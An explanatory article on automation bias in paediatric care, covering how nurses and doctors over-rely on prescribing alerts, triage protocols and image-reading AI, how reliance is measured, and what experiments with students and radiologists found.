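# Automation bias and professional judgement when software advises on children's care in clinics and schools

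## Software that advises on children's care, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that the software's errors become the user's errors. Psychologists first described it among aircraft crews. It became a concern in medicine with clinical decision support systems, which are programs that give a professional advice, a warning or a score about a particular patient. Children's hospitals, general practices, telephone advice lines and school health rooms all use such programs to recommend doses, urgency levels, diagnoses and referrals. A nurse or doctor usually makes the final decision, and the case for using imperfect software on children depends heavily on that person catching its mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied how well people catch such mistakes in adult medicine, or with volunteers who have no medical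 training. Few studies have directly measured this in children's clinicians or school nurses.

### What the software does and who decides

Most hospital doctors know decision support best from prescribing. Suppose a junior doctor orders paracetamol for a toddler who weighs 12 kilograms. The program multiplies the weight by a standard dose per kilogram (at 15 milligrams per kilogram, a single dose is 180 milligrams) and shows an alert if the order is far outside the expected range. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system that works in the usual way, though they used adult-style cases and the users were medical students. The alert appeared as soon as the student entered the prescription. The student could remove the medicine, or override the alert by typing a reason and prescribing anyway. An override is a recorded decision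 to go against an alert or recommendation. The doctor who signs the order makes the decision, although on a ward the pharmacist or the nurse who gives the drug can still stop it.

On a telephone line, the software gives advice through a triage protocol, a fixed set of questions that leads from a symptom to a level of urgency. For example, when a father calls about a feverish baby, the nurse opens the fever protocol, and the answer "seven weeks old" leads straight to an instruction that a doctor should see the baby at once. The nurse can normally raise the urgency if something in the call worries her, and the parent decides whether to follow the advice. In some services, including England's NHS 111, call handlers without clinical training take the first part of the call.

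Hospital wards use deterioration scores. A nurse enters a child's heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level, and the program adds up points for each abnormal value. Above a certain total, the hospital's rules require the nurse to call a doctor. The nurse may also call at a lower total, and the doctor decides on treatment.

Among image-reading software for children, the kind with the longest record estimates bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which helps to explain why a child is growing too slowly or too fast. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*, a news report on a 2026 narrative review, calls this the most mature use of AI for interpreting children's images, with more than a decade in clinics. A radiologist signs the result. Where radiologists are rare, a general clinician may have to read the X-ray. South African clinicians and Dutch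 engineers developed CAD4Kids for such places, to find pneumonia on children's chest X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a large hospital. It therefore missed about 24 of every 100 children with pneumonia and wrongly flagged about 20 of every 100 without it. The clinicians who most need the software's help are also the least able to spot these errors.

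Language models, AI systems that produce text, are the newest type of software to advise on children's care. For example, a paediatric trainee might describe a child with a rash and swollen joints and ask what the diagnosis could be. The trainee and the supervising doctor then decide what to do with the reply. A chat window usually has no override button, so there is no record when a doctor disagrees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

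School health record software offers relatively little advice. When a pupil with asthma comes in wheezing, the record displays the care plan, the permitted inhaler and perhaps a warning that this is the third visit in a week. The school nurse, often the only clinician in the building, decides whether to send the child back to class, ring a parent or call an ambulance. The child's own doctor decides whether to change the prescription.

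### Errors of commission and of omission

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, who studied air crews. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, a nurse thinks a child sounds seriously ill, but a triage protocol wrongly recommends care at home and she passes that advice on. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a doctor orders a tenfold overdose for a newborn, but the dose checker has no entry for that drug in newborns, so no alert appears and the doctor assumes the dose is safe.

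Omission errors are harder to see because nobody records an alert that never came. People may also be more prone to them, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classes a case as normal.

People miss things without any software, so a miss alone does not prove automation bias. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students without decision support failed to detect the planted prescribing error in 49% of scenarios. Misses are evidence of the software's effect only if they are more frequent with faulty software than with none.

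The literature does not use its terms consistently. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, treats the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat over-reliance as the visible outcome, accepting incorrect advice, and automation bias as one possible cause. Another is complacency, meaning lax monitoring of a system that the user believes is reliable, which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links to doing several tasks at once. The second usage is more careful because it allows for over-reliance without complacency, as when a doctor checks everything but finds the wrong advice persuasive and accepts it.

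*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance as observable behaviour and trust as an attitude. The two often go together, but a nurse can distrust a protocol and follow it anyway, perhaps because following it is easier to defend afterwards. A questionnaire in which nurses rate their trust in a program therefore does not measure automation bias.

### Two neighbouring problems

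Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings because too many of them are irrelevant. It makes people more likely to ignore the software, whereas automation bias makes them more likely to follow it. Both can affect the same doctor on the same shift. She might dismiss the twentieth irrelevant drug-interaction warning without reading it, then an hour later take the absence of a warning as proof that a dose is safe.

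People also refuse good advice for reasons that have nothing to do with tiredness. They may feel sure of their own ability, or regard a program's advice as inferior because a program produced it, an attitude that researchers call algorithm aversion. The students of Lyell and colleagues overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of the scenarios that contained them, although every one of those alerts concerned a medicine that the patient should not have had. Each student met only about six alerts in the entire experiment, so sheer volume can hardly be the explanation. (They did know that alerts were occasionally wrong.)

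A hospital's override rate alone does not show whether clinicians were right to override the software. The log records an override the same way whether the clinician correctly dismissed a false alarm or dismissed a true one, which may be fatal. Hospitals want appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians take advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues point out that this is only possible when the software's errors have some pattern. If errors are entirely random, the user cannot tell which advice to doubt, and does best by following whichever is better on average, the person or the program. A user who knows where errors cluster can do better than either alone. In children's care, errors cluster in several places.

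### How advice about children goes wrong

Many children's doses scale with weight, so a wrong weight makes every dose calculated from it wrong. Suppose a five-year-old weighs 20 kilograms (44 pounds), and somebody types 44 into the field for kilograms. The program recommends 2.2 times the right dose. Its safety check will not flag this, because the dose is right for a child who weighs 44 kilograms. Only someone who looks at the child, or remembers roughly what a five-year-old weighs, could catch the error.

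Normal values and anatomy also change with age. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but worrying in a fifteen-year-old, so a deterioration score set to the wrong age band will either trigger constant alarms or fail to trigger one when it should. In infants, the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is large enough to show on a chest X-ray, and the heart takes up more of the chest's width than it does in an adult. Muringathuparambil and colleagues list both among the normal features that a model trained mostly on adult data may mishandle.

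Such models have been trained on data from very few children. Among the large public collections of chest X-rays compared in the same paper, children make up less than 1% of ChestX-ray14 (about 112,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (about 377,000), less than 2% of CheXpert, and about 3% of PadChest. A collection from Guangzhou consists entirely of children but has only 5,856 images. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* notes that patients range from premature babies to very heavy adolescents, so even a cohort that looks large becomes small once it is split by age, weight and disease.

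When hospitals or researchers apply adult tools to children anyway, performance usually drops. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies that had tried this without adapting the software, and 18 of them reported worse results. For lung nodules, sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Performance was worst in children aged two and under on every type of task. The 20 studies drew on only 16 groups of patients, several of them small or highly selected, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that performance drops. AuntMinnieEurope mentions an adult-trained tuberculosis program with a sensitivity as low as 19% in children. At that rate, it would miss about four in five children with the disease.

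A label that permits use in children does not guarantee that an AI device was validated in children. Laborie and colleagues report that, of 149 AI devices with such a label in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had data from adults only. For the other 99, there was no information on whether the data included children.

MedGemma, a model that reads images and writes text about them, answered 84% of questions correctly in a 200-case test on chest X-rays, against 77% for the best of the trainee radiologists tested. Muringathuparambil and colleagues then gave it the X-ray of an infant with a large pericardial effusion, a collection of fluid around the heart that had visibly swollen the heart's outline. Its report described a normal heart size and clear lungs. One infant does not establish an error rate, but a wrong report that is both confident and reassuring invites an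 omission error.

### Measuring reliance with two rates

To find out whether a user can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to know what the user would have done alone. The usual method has two steps: the participant judges the case, sees the advice, and judges again. Schemmer and colleagues used it to define two rates, which under plainer names are these:

Adoption rate for correct advice = (cases where the user was first wrong, the advice was right, and the user switched to it) ÷ (all cases where the user was first wrong and the advice was right)

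Retention rate for correct judgement = (cases where the user was first right, the advice was wrong, and the user kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the user was first right and the advice was wrong)

Both rates run from 0 to 1. A low adoption rate means under-reliance, and a low retention rate means over-reliance. The rates exclude cases in which the user and the software agree from the start, because nobody can know whether the user relied on the advice or on her own judgement. They also exclude cases in which both are wrong, because a user who then reaches the right answer did not get it from either source.

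*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports two simpler measures that miss the distinction. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. A nurse who followed every piece of advice without reading it would score 100% on both.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A nurse and a program each assess the same 100 children. Both are right in 73 cases, only the program in 17, only the nurse in 7, and neither in 3. Assume that nothing changes where the two agree or where both are wrong. The nurse alone gets 73 + 7 = 80 right and the program alone gets 73 + 17 = 90. With the advice on her screen, the nurse's score is

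73 + 17 × adoption rate + 7 × retention rate

| How the invented nurse treats the advice | Adoption rate | Retention rate | Right out of 100 | Program errors she had first judged correctly but lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 90 | 7 |
| Tells right from wrong fairly well | 65% | 65% | 88.6 | 2.45 |
| Equally slow to adopt, but never talked out of a right answer | 65% | 100% | 91.05 | 0 |

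If the nurse always defers to the program, accuracy rises from 80 to 90. By average accuracy alone, the program is a success. But the seven errors that she would have caught now reach children, and her review no longer affects the results.

In the 65% row, the nurse accepts 65% of the good advice that contradicts her and only 35% of the bad. She still does worse than the program alone, which makes this row more awkward for anyone who trusts human oversight. To beat the program while accepting 65% of its good advice, she would have to keep more than 85% of her correct judgements when it contradicts her. If the two rates are equal, both must exceed about 71%. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results better than either the person or the program achieves alone, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. Only the last of the four rows meets that standard.

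If she switches in a fixed share of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong, her score is always between 80 and 90 and rises with that share. A human check improves on the program's accuracy only if the person distinguishes right advice from wrong well enough. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the same two rates to advice from language models, measures this by dividing the share of correct advice that users adopt by the share of wrong advice that they adopt. A value of 1 means that they don't distinguish between the two. The nurse in the 65% row has a value of about 1.9.

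Real people can be much more stubborn than this nurse. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, online volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was designed to be wrong half the time. Those who saw the advice without any explanation adopted 30% of the correct advice that contradicted them and kept 72% of their own correct judgements. At those rates, the invented nurse would score 83, seven points lower than by always following the advice. Judging hotel reviews is very different from assessing a feverish infant, and the volunteers had no expertise to defend. But 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, so most of what researchers know about these rates comes from novices.

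Both rates are also hard to measure in practice, because they require a judgement the user made before seeing the advice, and ordinary clinical software seldom prompts the user for one. It displays the alert or urgency level straight away, and the hospital's records hold only the final decision. To measure omission errors, researchers must also treat the absence of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong.

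The formula also treats all cases as equally serious. If the 17 cases that the program corrects are mostly unnecessary trips to the emergency department, and the 7 in which it introduces an error include an infant with fluid around the heart, the program may do more harm than good despite the rise from 80 to 90.

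## How clinicians and nurses come to rely on advice: the theory

A nurse with a new dose calculator probably checks its answers at first. A year later she may check very few of them, without having decided to stop. Psychologists have several explanations for this change, but they developed most of them in factories and cockpits, so the implications for children's care are largely predictions.

### How checking declines

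Suppose a children's ward introduces a program that calculates infusion rates. For the first few weeks, a nurse checks each result by hand and the answers always match, so her trust in it grows. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes reliability as the strongest influence on trust in a system. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, reports that people question automation less once it seems right at least 70% of the time. That is a very low threshold, since no hospital would keep a program that got three in ten infusion rates wrong.

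Her attention then moves from the hand calculations, which have never turned up a mistake, to a vomiting child and a father with questions. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions often apply to a ward nurse at seven in the evening.

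Checking the program's advice takes a nurse time, and skipping a check seldom has a visible consequence. If she misses a fluid rate that is slightly too high, the child will most likely pass more urine and go home well. Nobody finds the error, so it seems to her that the program was right again.

A nurse may also feel that the decision is no longer entirely hers. The pharmacy approved the program, the hospital paid for it, and she may assume that somebody tested it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians may transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* interprets both commission and omission errors in this way. This is only an interpretation, since a nurse who misses an error because she is busy may feel just as responsible as before.

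### What the main accounts predict

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where people supervise a machine doing work they used to do by hand. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that by an irony she meant a solution that makes a problem bigger. Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

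Bainbridge saw two obstacles to having a person monitor a computer. First, people cannot watch for a rare event for long. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she put the limit at about half an hour, even for the highly motivated. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Second, a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the person cannot redo its decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if a hospital bought the program to make up for poor human judgement, that same judgement is a weak test of the program's results.

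Her account predicts that people monitor a system less well the longer it has run without trouble. It also implies that the users of the most successful systems may need the most training, partly because unused skills fade. The half-hour limit applies more to a nurse watching a bedside monitor than to a doctor who receives ten separate recommendations in a day, but both have to judge a program that is usually better at the task than they are.

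Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues put more weight on effort, because accepting the program's answer is easier than looking for oneself. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues on two effects of such advice: people become less likely to seek out other diagnostic information, and less likely to process what they have "in cognitively complex ways". A doctor may therefore never open a child's growth chart, or she may open it, see that the recorded weight has doubled since the spring, and accept the program's dose anyway. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants looked at everything they needed and still followed wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". On this account, a quiet shift offers only limited protection, because people save effort even when they have time.

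*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats attention as central to complacency, which sets in when manual tasks distract people from the automated one. A nurse should therefore check a program's advice less well when three children need her at once than on a quiet night. But Bainbridge mentions a 1972 report by Sinaiko in which people left most assignment decisions to a computer when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy. Perhaps they trusted the computer only with easy work, in which case what users believe about a program's abilities matters as much as how busy they are.

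Parasuraman and Manzey also brought complacency and automation bias into a single model, as overlapping results of the same mental processes. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by saying that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. They studied the first failure after repeated correct operation, which matters because, as Romeo and Conti note, the first failure can damage trust particularly badly. In an experiment that plants an error in every third case, participants who notice one may become warier than a nurse whose program has worked for months.

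In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task. Most researchers in the field had believed until then that it occurred only when people were doing several things at once. The single tasks were typically diagnostic, and they had high verification complexity, meaning that it was hard to tell whether the automation was right. Their account predicts that reliance depends on the kind of advice as well as on how busy the user is. A paracetamol dose can be checked with one multiplication, but a radiologist must read the X-ray again to check a bone age, and a telephone nurse must repeat much of the call to check an urgency level. The absence of an alert is harder still to check, because the doctor has nothing on the screen to indicate what to look up.

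The review compared different studies, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. Few of the studies reported whether errors with automation were significantly more common than errors without it. Lyell and colleagues therefore tested complexity directly in their prescribing experiment. The short scenarios contained six pieces of information and three medicines to prescribe, and the long ones contained 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. In some of the short scenarios, the program interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither the longer scenarios nor the interruptions made the students more prone to automation bias.

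This result is weak evidence against both the attention account and Lyell and Coiera's own. Students working without alerts missed about as many errors in the long scenarios as in the short ones, so the extra information had hardly made the task harder. The drug reference was also equally easy to open in both, so looking up any one medicine took the same effort.

The accounts lead to different remedies. If competing tasks are the cause, a hospital should give the nurse a few minutes without interruption for high-risk doses. If Skitka and Mosier are right, the nurse might still glance at the answer and agree with it. Lyell and Coiera would reduce the mental work of checking, for example by showing the weight, the dose per kilogram and the date of weighing side by side. Bainbridge would add practice with rare failures, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Clinical software rarely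 does, because a wrong dose usually appears in the same box and typeface as a right one.

### Why rare errors are hard to learn from

Users may find out about only a few of a program's mistakes. In an invented example, a nurse receives 10 recommendations a day, of which 1 in 50 is wrong, so she receives a wrong one every 5 working days on average. If only 1 error in 10 comes to light, she learns of one about every ten weeks. The program's error rate is 2%, but the rate she observes is 0.2%.

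In her first four weeks, the nurse will receive 200 recommendations, about four of them wrong. If each recommendation independently has a 1 in 500 chance of being an error she hears about, the chance that she hears of none is (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67%. About two in three nurses would therefore form their opinion of the program during a month in which they heard of no mistakes.

The share of errors that come to light also depends on how thoroughly the nurse checks. If she checked everything thoroughly, she would find an error every week and know the true rate. As she checks less, she finds fewer errors, the program looks more reliable, and she has even less reason to check.

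Greater accuracy strengthens this effect. The table assumes that the nurse still receives 10 recommendations a day and that 1 error in 10 still comes to light. The last column shows the checking time she would need to find one error if she spent two minutes on every recommendation and never missed a mistake.

| Recommendations that are wrong | She meets an error every | She learns of one every | Checking time per error found |
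|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5 working days | 50 working days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 20 working days | 200 working days | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 working days | 1,000 working days | 33 hours 20 minutes |

With the most accurate program, she learns of a mistake about once in four years, and may well have changed jobs by then. The remaining errors are each harder to catch because she expects them less and has had less practice with similar ones. They may also be subtler, if the developers have already removed the obvious ones.

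Better software can still be worth having. Suppose 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong and the nurse catches half the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong and she misses 10. If the developers reduce the error rate to 1 in 200, only 5 are wrong, so children are safer even if she stops checking altogether. After a smaller improvement, she may miss more errors than before. At 1 in 80, 12.5 are wrong, and if she relaxes and catches only a tenth of them, she misses 11.25. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a hospital cannot work out the benefit of an upgrade from the program's accuracy alone.

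### The argument that deference is rational

On a rival account, the nurse is behaving sensibly rather than showing a weakness that needs correcting. If the program is right more often than she is, following it will usually be the better choice, and checking it takes time from other children. The problem is then that she has poor information about when the program fails.

The same example can make this precise. A check is worth doing when

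chance of an error × harm that the check would prevent > cost of the check

Harm can be measured crudely in minutes of nursing time. With a true error rate of 1 in 50, a two-minute check is worth doing whenever an undetected error would take up more than 100 minutes. But the nurse's experience suggests a rate of 1 in 500, which raises the threshold to 1,000 minutes. If an error would bring a child back for an afternoon of observation, taking up 300 minutes, she will skip the check even though it is worth doing. Her reasoning is sound, but the error rate she is using is ten times too low.

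This defence does not extend to errors that could kill a child, which justify a two-minute check at either rate. If nurses were only weighing the time a check takes against the harm it might prevent, they would check potentially lethal doses much more often than doses where an error would do little harm. Where they skip checks on both equally often, the psychological accounts explain their behaviour better.

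Deferring to the program can also be reasonable after a nurse has checked its advice and disagrees. In the earlier example of 100 children, only the program was right in 17 cases and only the nurse in 7. To justify overruling the program, the nurse needs a clue that is at least 17 ÷ 7, or about 2.4, times as common when the program is wrong as when it is right. A toddler who looks half the weight shown on the screen is such a clue. Vague unease might be one too, but she could learn that only from experience with known errors.

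A clinician's confidence may not help her much in judging advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Knowing where errors cluster would help the nurse more than a general warning. Suppose infants account for one recommendation in ten but half of all errors. With an overall error rate of 1 in 50, advice about infants is then wrong 1 time in 10, and advice about older children 1 time in 90. If she checked only the advice about infants, she would spend two minutes a day instead of twenty and could still find half the errors. Romeo and Conti call the general aim trust calibration, which means matching trust to what a system can do.

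The experiment by Lyell and colleagues partly supports both sides. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate, although about half were false by design. A student who believed the briefing had good reason to follow most of the alerts, so some of what the experiment counted as bias was trust in the researchers' word. But the researchers also told students to double-check with the drug reference and to follow the reference if it disagreed with an alert. Some of the medicines could have seriously harmed a real patient, and the reference was close at hand. A student who skipped it was not making the best use of the available information, unless she reasoned that no real patient was at risk.

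"Looking but not seeing" is harder to explain with the rational account. Someone who has opened the right page has done most of the work of checking. She may have decided that the program was more reliable than the page, but she may equally have failed to take in what she read. An experiment could help to separate these explanations by telling one group exactly which patients the program handles badly. If their over-reliance disappeared, poor information would have been the main cause.

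However sensible the nurse's deference may be, it still removes the human check that her hospital was counting on.

### Predictions for children's care

The accounts suggest several reasons why errors in advice about children might be especially hard to catch. These are all predictions, because the evidence for the accounts comes mainly from other settings.

Adult patients can often provide an independent check on the advice. A patient may say that he is allergic to penicillin, that his tablets are usually white, or that the new medicine makes him dizzy. A baby can only cry or go quiet, and many things cause both, so nurses are likely to learn of fewer errors in babies' care. If the share of errors that come to light in the invented example fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, the nurse would learn of one every 100 working days instead of every 50.

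The professional's own knowledge of the child matters more for the same reason. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Without that preparation, an operator who suddenly had to take over would have very little information to act on. Similarly, a nurse who has looked after a toddler all morning knows that he stopped playing at eleven, while a doctor who arrives because of a deterioration score may have only the score and a few minutes.

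Parents can supply information the software lacks, though at school they are usually not in the room. A mother may know that her son weighed 11 kilograms last week, or that this cry is unlike his usual one. On the rational account, her objection should make a nurse doubt the program. Skitka and Mosier's account predicts that the nurse will ask fewer questions once an answer is on the screen, and so may never hear what the mother knows. Both predictions could be true, in which case parents who speak up would protect their children better than parents who wait to be asked.

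A lone school nurse has no colleague to ask for a quick second opinion. Checking may mean ringing a doctor and waiting, so Lyell and Coiera's account predicts that she will accept more advice unchecked. Other pupils may be queuing, which, on the attention account, should make this more likely. She also sees few seriously ill children, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases and under time pressure. After she sends a child home, she may never learn the diagnosis.

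Her sense of responsibility is less predictable. With no other clinician in the building, she might check the program's advice more carefully because the decision is plainly hers, or she might rely on the program as she would on a colleague.

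## Controlled experiments with prescribing alerts and image-reading software

Theories of reliance predict that clinicians will fail to correct some of a program's errors. To find out how many, researchers show clinicians cases with known answers, plant wrong advice in some of them, and compare the clinicians' decisions with those made without software. In most of these experiments, the participants were medical students or radiologists, and the patients were adults.

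### How the experiments work

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to see each case without software, with correct advice or with wrong advice. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors miss a planted dosing error in a child's drug chart when they have no software, and 50 of another 100 miss it when a dose checker raises no alert. About 30 of those 50 misses would probably have happened anyway, so the checker's failure to raise an alert probably accounts for about 20.

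Other researchers ask for a judgement both before and after the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, did this online with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant judged three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. The program had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 hospital examinations, so the researchers did not need to plant errors. Its feedback generally made participants more accurate, except when it was wrong or when students were judging images with an abnormality.

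Asking participants for a first answer may encourage them to defend it. In a clinic, the advice is often on the screen before the doctor has formed a view, so this design may underestimate how much doctors rely on it.

Both designs can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, but not how often this happens on a ward. If a program is wrong 1 time in 50, each participant would need about 1,500 cases to see 30 errors, so researchers make errors far more common than they are in practice. This may make participants warier than they would be at work. Participants also know that no patient is at risk, which may make them less careful, and that researchers are recording their answers, which may make them more careful. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

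The usual design also doesn't test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice. In a hospital, though, a program's error can mislead more doctors than a colleague's, because the program can give the same wrong answer to everyone who uses it.

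### Diagnosis and prescribing

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies from several fields and concluded that automation bias was "a fairly robust and generic effect". When they pooled four health care studies, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (risk ratio 1.26). If clinicians working alone got 20 decisions in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. The effect is modest, and the estimate comes from only a few studies of quite different tasks.

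In one of the best-known early findings on diagnostic programs, clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. The finding comes from Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, who tested whether consulting two programs improved clinicians' own diagnoses. They objected that most researchers had tested only the accuracy of such programs, without clinicians as the users. Reviewers still cite the 6% figure, which also appears in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

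Six per cent is a share of all cases, so it understates how often clinicians gave up a correct judgement when the program was wrong. If the clinician was right at first and the program wrong in one case in five, clinicians gave way in 30% of those cases.

Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing alerts in 2017 on 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients: three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Every case included one medicine that the patient should not have had. When the software was incorrect, it flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

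| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

These figures are easy to misquote. The rise in missed errors from 49.1% to 77.8%, which the paper calls "28.7% more", is a rise of 28.7 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms. The paper's figures for all prescribing errors are relative changes. Students made 58.8% fewer errors with correct alerts and 86.6% more with incorrect ones. Those totals include slips unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose wrongly.

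Alerts can mislead students in this way and still make prescribing safer overall. Let *p* be the share of dangerous prescriptions that a program flags. If students behaved as they did in the experiment, the share they missed would be

8.3% × *p* + 77.8% × (1 − *p*)

This is lower than 49.1% whenever *p* is above about 0.41. With a program that flags 95% of dangerous prescriptions, students would miss about 12% of them. Even if they relied on it so heavily that they missed every error it did not flag, they would miss only about 13% overall. The calculation leaves out false alerts, which led students to withhold medicines that patients needed.

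The experiment may exaggerate the effect of a missing alert. Every case contained exactly one dangerous medicine, and whenever the software was incorrect, it both missed that medicine and gave a false alert. After a few cases, a student could have noticed that each had only one dangerous medicine, assumed the false alert had identified it, and stopped looking.

Wrong doses are a particular worry in children's care, but incorrect alerts increased missed dose errors less than missed drug errors. Students missed 55 dose errors without alerts and 72 with incorrect alerts, in a similar number of cases. Over the same cases, the number of wrong drugs they missed rose from 57 to 116. Perhaps students already missed so many dose errors without alerts that incorrect alerts could not add many more. The cases were adult-style, so the experiment is weak evidence about weight-based doses, which require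 a calculation to check.

Some students did use the drug reference, and when they overrode a false alert they often explained that the reference listed no such interaction. But others overrode correct alerts with reasons such as "patient usual dose", which suggests that they had trouble recognising good advice as well as bad. Only seven of the 120 students had any previous training in electronic prescribing, so experienced doctors might do better.

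### Radiologists reading mammograms

Experiments with breast X-rays suggest that radiologists' years of practice only partly protect them from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

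When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a screening service. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That group had only five members, so 45.5% is a rough estimate.

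The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice and had no condition without advice, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have graded 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice added about 30 points and wrong advice removed about 30. If they would have graded 70% correctly, right advice added about 10 and wrong advice removed about 50. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment does show that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, at least after ten correct ones.

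In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham made the missing comparison between judgements with and without software. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms without software while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the set so that the program missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms.

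On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience and had already found most of the cancers in these images on their own, so lack of skill cannot explain the fall.

With the software, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the program had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. Automation bias would have had the opposite effect. The program displayed any area scoring 10 or more, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the software. If low scores did reassure readers,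 the program's advice in these cases was correct, even though the researchers counted its marks as errors.

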